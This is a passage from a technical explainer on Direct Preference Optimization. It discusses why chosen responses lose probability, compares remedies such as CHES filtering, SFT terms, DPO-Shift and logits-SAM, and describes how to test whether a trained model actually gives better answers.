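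Similarity explains less about long responses. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any response's probability, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they found no simple rule for which responses gain probability. Their theory also covers only the change at one moment in training, not the accumulated effect of a whole run. Ren and Sutherland's measurements show that the most likely tokens gain probability, which partly fills this gap, but they don't show whether those tokens will lead to a good answer.

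The difference affects which data to choose. On-policy responses should help if squeezing is the main problem, because the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely, but they can make things worse if the main problem is similarity, as they may have done in the refusal experiment. Geng and colleagues suspected a related problem when pairs from two very strong models made their own model worse.

The GPT-2 Medium run meets the conditions for both causes. The model had not been through SFT, so it would rarely have written the dialogue responses in its training data. The chosen and rejected responses in such data also often share many words. The averages that Sasaki and Sato report can't show how much each cause contributed.

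### When a fall is harmless or expected

A chosen response can lose probability to other wordings of the same answer. If "The capital of France is Paris." becomes less likely because "Paris." has become more likely, the user still gets the right answer. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, which suggests that this loss of probability is often harmless there.

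The objective itself sometimes requires the chosen response to become less likely. In the earlier example about rain, the dry answer is better than the wrong one, so it would be the chosen response if the two were paired. Yet the best policy lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.43 because the clear answer is better still. Under the formula for the best policy, a response's probability rises only if its reward is more than β × ln Z. That threshold was 0.57 in the example, and the dry answer's reward was 0.5. The same applies to delta learning, where a weaker model may have written the chosen responses. Training should make the model better than those responses, so the probability of their exact wording should often fall.

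SFT on the chosen responses also makes their probability likely to fall later, because it trains the reference model to produce similar responses. Over responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. For the earlier policy that moved from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and their average is −0.51. The average is negative because one response can lose far more log-probability than another gains.

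Suppose SFT worked perfectly, so the reference model writes responses just like the chosen ones. New chosen responses from the same source are then like samples from the reference model, and any change to the model's distribution lowers their average log-probability. The upward push can still raise the probability of the particular chosen responses in the training data. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT before DPO led to a steeper fall in the probability of chosen responses, which is consistent with this argument. The argument doesn't explain every case, since Razin and colleagues also saw falls without SFT.

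A fall in the chosen response's probability is most worrying when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, so moving probability away from it is nearly always harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may be why several earlier papers found lower scores on mathematics and reasoning after DPO. There are many good ways to refuse an unsafe request, but their experiment shows that probability can still move from refusals to harmful answers.

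Ranking accuracy can stay high despite this harm because it measures only whether the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, that often remained true even as the chosen response lost probability. At the end of the worked example, "No" is 43 times as likely as "Never", but the model's most likely answer is "Yes".

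## Keeping the chosen response probable

Developers can try to stop the chosen response from losing probability by changing the preference pairs, the training before DPO, the loss or the optimiser. Most of these changes raise the response's probability, but their effect on the model's answers is less consistent.

### Removing pairs that are too alike

Razin and colleagues also tested a filter in their refusal experiment, in which DPO made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, which estimates how similarly the model represents the two responses, and trained only on the 5% with the lowest scores, about 18 of some 370 pairs. They used the version of the score that averages hidden states so that the filter would not select pairs by length.

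Filtering prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The changes in the chosen responses' average log-probability don't follow the same order as the refusal rates.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
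| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on all pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on pairs written by other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The filtered runs still made the chosen refusals much less probable, yet the models refused more often. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, because such pairs tend to have low scores. Training on them makes harmful answers less probable, and the probability lost by the chosen refusals likely goes to other refusals.

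Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the test on Gemma-2B-IT but removed only half of the pairs. The refusal rate rose from 80.5% to 84.6% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 78.5% on the test prompts. There were only about 65 test prompts, so the gain on them amounts to four more refusals. Ordinary DPO lowered the training rate only to 77.0% in their run, compared with 54.8% in the earlier test, which may explain why removing fewer pairs was enough.

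Scoring the pairs takes one forward pass over the dataset, which must be repeated for each new model because the scores depend on the model. The larger drawback is the lost data. In a general chat dataset, many useful pairs compare two decent answers, and a strict filter could remove the pairs that show the fine distinctions developers want to teach. Both tests of the filter used refusals, where the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart.

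On-policy responses should reduce the squeezing effect, but the refusal pairs show that this isn't enough, since they were on-policy too. The two responses in a pair also need to differ in the behavior being trained. If the model refuses a request in both samples, the developer can keep sampling until it complies, or leave the prompt out.

### Training on both responses before DPO

Ren and Sutherland also propose running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which slowed squeezing in their earlier experiment. SFT makes the rejected response more likely, but DPO then takes less probability from other responses.

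The first two rows below repeat the earlier example of the squeezing effect, in which D is the rejected output. In the last two rows, SFT has already made C and D more likely.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one push on D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Start after SFT on both responses | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After one push on D | 0.558 | 0.254 | 0.138 | 0.051 |

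After SFT on both responses, DPO raises A's probability by 0.108 and lowers D's by 0.099, so most of A's gain now comes from the response that DPO is meant to suppress. C loses 8% of its probability instead of 31%.

To test the method, Ren and Sutherland trained one model with two passes of SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, and a second model with two passes on the chosen responses alone. They then gave both models identical DPO training. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the first model.

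| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT makes the model slightly worse at first, as expected after training on rejected responses, but better once DPO has run. The size of the gain varies by judge. With Claude as the judge, there was almost no gain after two passes, which is already a fairly long run for DPO.

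The method doesn't necessarily protect the chosen response. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tested it on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO, while that of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. This fits the example above, where the extra SFT mainly protects responses other than the rejected one. The method is also a poor choice if the rejected responses are dangerous, because DPO then has to undo what the model has just learned from SFT.

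*From r to Q* (2024) reports that skipping SFT can make the chosen responses' implicit rewards rise instead of fall during DPO. But it also removes the stage that teaches the model to answer requests.

### Adding an SFT term

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen response makes a fall that both responses share count against the model:

new loss = DPO loss − λ × ln π(chosen)

The positive number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the addition. In the earlier worked example, the chosen and rejected responses started with log-probabilities of −42 and −38. Version 1 ended at −41 and −43, and version 2 at −45 and −47.

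| λ | Start | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.693 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| 0.03 | 1.953 | 1.668 | 1.788 |
| 0.1 | 4.893 | 4.538 | 4.938 |

With either positive λ, version 1 has the lower loss. But when the SFT term is weak, at λ = 0.03, version 2 still has a lower loss than the start, because its gain in margin outweighs the penalty for the chosen response's fall in probability. Its loss exceeds the starting loss only when λ is above about 0.085.

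The extra term adds λ to the multiplier on the upward push, which was β times the gradient weight. *3D-Properties* points out that the chosen response therefore keeps its upward push even when the rejected response's probability is close to zero. (The loss printed there has the wrong sign on the SFT term, although the gradient below it is correct.)

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tested five values of λ on the SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The best, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the raw win rate at 21.9%. They picked λ by its score on the same test, so this small gain may be slightly overstated.

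Their 0.03 is probably much weaker than the 0.03 in the table. They report that at λ = 0.5 the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which implies an SFT loss of about 1.4. That is a normal average per token but far too small for the sum over a whole response. Anyone who copies a value of λ needs to check whether the code averages or sums the SFT loss, since the two differ by a factor of 200 for a 200-token response.

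An SFT term also trains the model to copy the chosen responses. This helps if they are excellent but does harm if they are weaker than the model's own, as they often are in delta learning. The model that minimizes the new loss is no longer the reference model reweighted by reward, so β no longer has its exact meaning.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, penalises the chosen response only if it falls below its probability under the reference model:

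loss = −ln σ( margin − β × λ × max(0, ln ref(chosen) − ln π(chosen)) )

In version 1 the chosen response has gained probability, so the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.438. In version 2 its log-probability has fallen by 3, so with β = 0.1 and λ = 5 the penalty is 1.5 and the loss rises to 1.241, well above the starting value. Unlike the SFT term, the DPO-Positive penalty adds nothing once the chosen response is back at its original probability. But it penalizes decreases that the original objective requires, such as the one for the dry answer in the rain example. Mouiche and Bahi describe the method but leave it out of their comparison.

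Yuan and colleagues' own method, HyPO, deals with a different fault. If the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, DPO's updates start to shrink before the policy ranks the chosen one higher. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on those pairs, which made up about 45% of UltraFeedback even with the best of three reference models. It did better than the SFT term, with a length-controlled win rate of 28.8% and a raw one of 28.5%. But in the worked example it gives versions 1 and 2 the same margin, 0.2, so it doesn't penalise a fall in the probability of both responses.

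### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number s, usually a little below 1:

loss = −ln σ( implicit reward of chosen − s × implicit reward of rejected )

The push down on the rejected response is then s times as strong as the push up on the chosen one. With s = 0.95, the loss is only slightly lower for version 1 (0.446) than for version 2 (0.454).

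The earlier model with two weights shows the tradeoffs of this method and the SFT term. In the case where the chosen response lost probability, the gradient was (2, 1) for the chosen response and (3, 0) for the rejected one. The table gives the changes in log-probability at the first step with β = 0.1, as multiples of the learning rate.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
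| Ordinary DPO | −0.050 | −0.150 | 0.100 |
| With SFT term, λ = 0.03 | +0.100 | +0.030 | 0.070 |
| DPO-Shift, s = 0.75 | +0.025 | −0.038 | 0.063 |

Both methods reverse the fall in the chosen response's probability, but the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows more slowly. The SFT term also raises the rejected response's probability, because the two probabilities depend on the weights in similar ways. In this example, DPO-Shift raises the chosen response's probability only when s is below 0.83.

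*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a smaller s helps the chosen response on a given step only if the inner product of the two gradients is positive. With the SFT version of Llama 3 8B, the inner product was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. In the paper's experiments, smaller values of s gave the chosen responses more probability but left fewer pairs with a positive margin.

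The effect on answer quality was mixed. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores conversations out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with ordinary DPO, 6.12 with s = 0.5, 6.74 with s = 0.9 and 6.44 with s = 0.95. Some of these differences are probably noise, because s = 0.95 did worse than both s = 0.9 and ordinary DPO, even though it lies between them. On Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value of s beat ordinary DPO, but increasing s steadily from 0.95 to 1 during training raised the score from 6.88 to 7.04.

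Other evidence for DPO-Shift is weaker than it looks. With s = 0.95, the typical token in a held-out chosen response had a probability of about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after ordinary DPO. The model stayed much closer to the dataset's chosen responses, as intended, but those are not necessarily the best answers it could give. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift usually won direct comparisons when s was close to 1. However, their judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response was to it, which favours a method designed to stay close.

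Setting s below 1 also undermines the derivation, because the two β × ln Z(x) terms no longer cancel. Values above 1 need care too, since a run with s = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

Gradient-Gated DPO replaces the constant s with a gate, g, that depends on how likely the rejected response currently is. Mouiche and Bahi's reasoning is that the push down is useful while the rejected response is fairly likely and causes squeezing once it isn't. Their main version uses m, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens:

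g = σ( 50 × (m − 0.10) )

The gate g is 0.92 when m is 0.15, 0.50 when m is 0.10 and 0.08 when m is 0.05. The program treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training can't lower the loss by changing the gate. If the rejected response in the worked example has 20 tokens, g is 0.70 in version 1 and 0.44 in version 2, and the losses are 0.494 and 0.645. The smaller margin also keeps the gradient weight higher, so the upward push on the chosen response lasts longer.

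Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and measured changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Method | Growth of the gap | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

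The comparison with IPO is the fairest, because the gap grew by the same amount in both runs. Gating still left the chosen and unrelated responses more probable than IPO did. Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well as gating. DPO-Shift barely helped here, though it did help in Yang and colleagues' experiments on larger models.

Gating raised the chosen responses' probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. LLaMA-7B didn't need it, since its chosen responses lost only 0.06 under ordinary DPO on the same Anthropic data. In 32 comparisons of answers to 30 prompts, gated models beat their ungated versions between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but with so few prompts a result near 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The comparisons also share prompts and models, so the 32 results aren't independent.

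### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps the same loss but computes its gradient at a different point. Before each step, it moves the weights a short distance, ρ (rho), in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Luo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) move only the output layer, which holds the tokens' output vectors, and call this version logits-SAM.

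Shifting the weights in the direction that raises the DPO loss makes the chosen tokens less likely and the rejected ones more likely. The size of the push on a token is one minus its probability, so the gradient at the shifted weights pushes chosen tokens up slightly more and rejected tokens down slightly less. Luo and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that using this gradient slows the growth of the most likely wrong output and, under further conditions, slows the rejected output's fall. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of the chosen responses and stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability.

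The method increased training time by 2 to 3%, whereas shifting all the weights nearly doubles it. The results below compare the method with ordinary DPO.

| Model and test | Ordinary DPO | With logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, win rate against SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, win rate against SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1% | 13.9% |
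| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.49 | 5.79 |

The Pythia figures are for the best of three values of ρ. On dialogue, the other two gave 69.5% and 68.5%, both below ordinary DPO, so the gain there depends on the choice of ρ. On summaries, all three values did at least as well as ordinary DPO. Increasing ρ to 0.01 worsened results on both tasks.

In the refusal test, logits-SAM alone raised the refusal rate on test prompts from 72.3% to 75.4%, a gain of two refusals. Combining it with CHES filtering raised the rate to 87.7%, a gain of ten over the same baseline. This was the best result in the test. It suggests that the two remedies act on different parts of the problem, but it comes from one small model.

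### Matching the remedy to the symptom

If the sampled answers get worse and neither a lower learning rate nor an earlier checkpoint helps, the remedy depends on the cause.

| Symptom | Remedy | Main cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shift to the opposite meaning, and many pairs are near-duplicates | Remove pairs with high CHES scores | Most or half of the data | Good for refusals, from two groups; other tasks untested here |
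| Good answers become rare, and the chosen responses are better than the model's own | Small SFT term | Slower growth of the margin, more copying | Reliably raises probability; small gains in answers |
| Chosen response falls where few other answers are acceptable, as in mathematics | DPO-Positive | Resists some useful falls | Clear mechanism; no direct comparison with the newer methods here |
| Answers become repetitive after training on off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs, or SFT on both responses first | New samples and labels, or a longer SFT stage | SFT on both improved answers in one study but did not protect the chosen response in another |
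| Rejected responses become extremely unlikely and unrelated ones fall too | Gradient-Gated DPO | Smaller margin, a threshold to tune | Consistent effect on probabilities; answers tested on 30 prompts |
| Chosen response falls slightly, and a smaller margin is acceptable | DPO-Shift with s near 1 | Fewer pairs ranked correctly | Mixed results across models |
| The data and loss must stay as they are | Logits-SAM | ρ to tune, 2 to 3% more time | Several tests by one group |
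| The rejected response stays more likely than the chosen one | HyPO | Less restraint from the reference model | Promising, from one group |

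## Testing whether the trained model behaves better

After a DPO run, a developer can check whether the margin has grown, whether the policy now assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and whether the model writes better answers. Each needs its own measurement, though people often treat success on one as success on all three.

### A larger margin with the wrong response ahead

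Take the pair from the earlier worked example again, with β = 0.1.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Loss | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −38 | 0.693 | Rejected, by a factor of 55 |
| Policy partway through training | −41.5 | −40.5 | 0.554 | Rejected, by a factor of 2.7 |
| Policy at the tipping point | −41 | −41 | 0.513 | Neither |

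Partway through training, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is logged as correct, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to generate the rejected response as the chosen one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by c, the trained model ranks the chosen response higher if and only if the loss on that pair is below −ln σ(β × c). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.513 for a gap of 4 and 0.018 for a gap of 40. A gap of 40 is not unusual, since two 400-token responses have one if their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1.

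At a loss of 0.018, the pair's gradient weight has also fallen to 0.018, from 0.5 at the start, so the pair adds little to the gradient by the time its order would change. A smaller β keeps the weight higher. With β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.40 when a gap of 40 closes, although the log-ratios have to move just as far.

### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, with no comparison to the reference model. Chen and colleagues measured it for public models on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Most models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60%.

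They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the best policy satisfies

odds of chosen over rejected = reference odds × (α ÷ (1 − α))^(1/β)

With α at 70% and β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800. This is large enough to overturn a reference gap of 4, which is a factor of 55, but not a gap of 40.

The table compares four models with this ideal on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how the raters split. The ideal depends on β, so the figures are medians over a range of β values. The last two columns use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum.

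| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap between a model and its ideal ranges from 19 points (Gemma, scored per token) to 59 points (Llama 2, scored on whole responses). The whole-response scores are probably below 50% because people often prefer the longer response, and extra tokens lower its probability. The gap also makes DPO look a little worse than it should, because the ideal assumes perfect training on these comparisons, whereas Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

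The training runs in the same paper are better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When Pythia's loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

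Later measurements, including those from the HyPO experiments, support the idea that reference models often favor the rejected response before training begins. *P²-DPO* (2026) scored how well preference pairs suited a model that handles images and text, with large negative scores marking a poor fit. Scores were negative for 68% of pairs from an outside dataset, compared with 9% and 44% for two sets built from the model's own responses. Neither the HyPO experiments nor *P²-DPO* repeated the count of reversed pairs, which still comes from only one dataset and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

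Researchers disagree more about whether ranking accuracy is the right thing to measure. Wills and colleagues define accuracy by the change from the reference model, so they would count the pair at the start of this section as a success. Chen and colleagues object that users receive samples from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. The objection is fair, but weaker for long responses. A response with a log-probability of −42 turns up about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, so users will see neither response in that pair. How the model ranks the two matters mainly as evidence of how it treats similar text.

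A rise in ranking accuracy doesn't reliably mean a higher win rate. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from successive checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B during DPO. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving.

### When the answers get worse anyway

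*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the margin and the order both look right. The reference model writes good or mediocre answers and almost never terrible ones, so the preference data sampled from it contain only good and mediocre answers. The probabilities below are invented to fit the example.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.09 |
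| Mediocre (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Terrible (not in the data) | almost 0 | 0.90 |

The good answer was 1.5 times as likely as the mediocre one and is now 9 times as likely. With β = 0.1, this lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.608, even though the model now gives the terrible answer to nine users in ten.

A milder version of this happened in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), where the model's output had to follow a fixed format. The paper compares DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. At low values of β, DPO damaged the format on unfamiliar requests. GRPO preserved the format in every case, even with no KL penalty, because each malformed response it sampled received a reward of −1. DPO on a fixed dataset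 doesn't train on the malformed responses its model produces, so it can't correct them.

### What the 2023 experiments showed

Rafailov and colleagues tested the text their models generated. Their cleanest experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large in 22 runs, covering several methods and settings. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward of the model's own samples and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both measurements matter because a method can gain reward by drifting further from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, ahead even of a version of PPO that used the true reward.

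"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with PPO. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely token. DPO's win rate also fell less at high temperatures, where PPO's could drop to the level of the original GPT-J.

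They then compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, using people as well as GPT-4.

| Judge | Share preferring DPO to PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, asked also to consider conciseness | 54% |
| People | 58% |

GPT-4 picked a different winner when the question changed. With the simpler question, it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Rafailov and colleagues used the other question for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. That choice was sensible, but it also happened to favour DPO. The human win rate comes from a sample of 272, so its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%.

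The same two models also summarised news articles without further training. At temperature 0, the DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and the PPO model's did so 26% of the time. DPO kept its lead over PPO on the new subject, but both models lost most comparisons.

The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that someone else had trained and found no setting at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with a baseline that samples 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well as this method, which takes a lot of compute.

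These results showed that DPO works on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence that it beats reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues attribute part of DPO's lead to a weak reward model. That can't explain the film-review result, where one version of PPO used the true reward. The PPO runs there may have been hard to optimise, which was a common complaint about PPO in 2023.

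### Fresh samples and reinforcement learning

Later comparisons mostly favor reinforcement learning. Lambert, summarizing several controlled reports, puts DPO and its variants "a hair behind" it. The gap can be much wider if the DPO pairs are never refreshed.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the latest version of the policy replaced the model generating the responses. One set of runs trained on mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Another trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model picking the best and worst responses.

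| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses generated once before training | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

An older version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval answers, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard ones. Ordinary DPO scored well below online DPO and GRPO on all three tests. Online DPO and GRPO were close in mathematics, and each did better on one of the two chat tests. Updating the generator every 10 steps kept most of the benefit, and in mathematics updating it every 100 steps was enough, giving an accuracy of 58.9%. Less frequent updates are convenient because the program can generate many responses in parallel between them.

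The ordinary DPO runs used responses from the starting model itself, but these became less representative of the policy's output as the policy changed. Some runs also updated the reference model along with the generator. In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed raised the risk that responses would become extremely short, so the gain from online training isn't due to fresh responses alone.

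Results in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) suggest that the choice of reference model may affect how well the trained model performs. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those from a fixed dataset with the same prompts and reward model. The researchers then kept the fixed dataset, but at every step they replaced the reference model with the previous step's policy and limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, the gap disappeared for DPO, GRPO and a third method.

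Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap fully also required the limit on ratios. The method also depends on suitable data, and results were significantly worse on the quarter of the dataset that the starting model found least likely, where a typical token had a probability between about 0.36 and 0.70. Liu and colleagues explain the result with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. The experiments support the method much more firmly than this explanation, since updating the reference model and limiting the ratios could help for ordinary reasons of optimisation.

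*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) varied the training method and model size while keeping the code and model family fixed. It trained all the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is for a variant of GRPO.

| Qwen 2.5 size (parameters) | Before training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
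| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | not run |

DPO performed worse than both alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, but much better than SFT at 7 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter result also did not hold on a harder mathematics test, where five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another and reinforcement learning came fourth.

Li also tried 19 other preference losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better than ordinary DPO. This is a good reason to be wary of trying one variant after another, but it is only weak evidence that the variants make no difference. DPO's score varied by about 2.3 points from run to run, and with five runs per loss, even an apparent gain of 3.9 points for DPO-Positive was not statistically significant.

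### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the training pairs were sampled from the current policy. A study that uses fresh samples for reinforcement learning and a fixed dataset for DPO compares data as well as algorithms. When Lanchantin and colleagues used fresh samples for both, most of the difference between the two methods disappeared.

Fresh samples also have limits. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training can only use what the model produces. If a small model never solves a problem, sampling the model again yields no correct solution to prefer. Li offers a related explanation for the change between the two smallest models, suggesting that reinforcement learning pulled ahead only once the model could solve enough problems to learn from its own successes.

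The quality of the reward also matters, as Shi and colleagues found in the GPT-2 Large experiments described earlier. According to their theory, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF when the policy and the reward model have the same shortcomings. But if only the policy is too limited, online DPO can remain behind RLHF however the developer samples the responses. Shi and colleagues also trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and found that a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. A study with few pairs may therefore produce different results from one with hundreds of thousands.

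The scoring method can also change which model appears better. In Li's tests, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the program accepted a correct answer in any form, and 10.7% when it required one format. Under the strict rule, training that taught only the format would look like a large gain in mathematics. Scores for chat answers also depend on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model won 83.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with one judge and 62.8% with another.

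### A test procedure

The easiest test to run uses held-out pairs whose prompts don't appear in the training data. For each pair, the developer records the margin, whether the chosen response ranks higher, and the change in each response's log-probability. It helps to report ranking accuracy separately for pairs that the reference model got right and wrong, because a high overall accuracy may come almost entirely from pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Some pairs should come from a different source, because of the formatting clues discussed earlier.

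It is still necessary to read what the model writes. The blind comparison with the SFT model's answers, described earlier for checkpoints, also works for the finished model. An AI judge should see each pair of answers in both orders, because some judges favour whichever comes first. People should check a sample of its choices. Repeating the comparison with a second judge or a reworded question will show whether the winner depends on the wording, as it did in 2023.

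Detecting a small improvement takes many prompts. If the DPO model wins 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a 50% win rate. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the gain comes from the method or from one lucky run. In Li's work, two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li also found that a software fault had kept the data in the same order in earlier runs, so their perfect agreement was not evidence that the result was repeatable.

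Answer length needs a separate check. Suppose the DPO model wins 300 of 500 comparisons, or 60%. Its answer is much longer in 400 of them, and it wins 252 of those. In the other 100, the answers are about equally long, and it wins 48. The 60% may then reflect little more than the judge's preference for long answers. A hundred comparisons are too few to be sure, so the next step is to collect more pairs of similar length or use a length-controlled win rate. Asking people whether the extra text was useful also helps, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

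The developer checks for lost abilities by running the SFT and DPO models on tasks that the preference data didn't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat, its AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as judge roughly doubled, from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the loss, with scores of 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500. By contrast, Li found that training on school mathematics moved the average of three general tests by less than 0.3 points, and *CroCo* reports no catastrophic forgetting even with pairs from another model. Scoring each task both strictly and leniently helps the developer tell whether the model has lost a skill or just stopped using the expected answer format.

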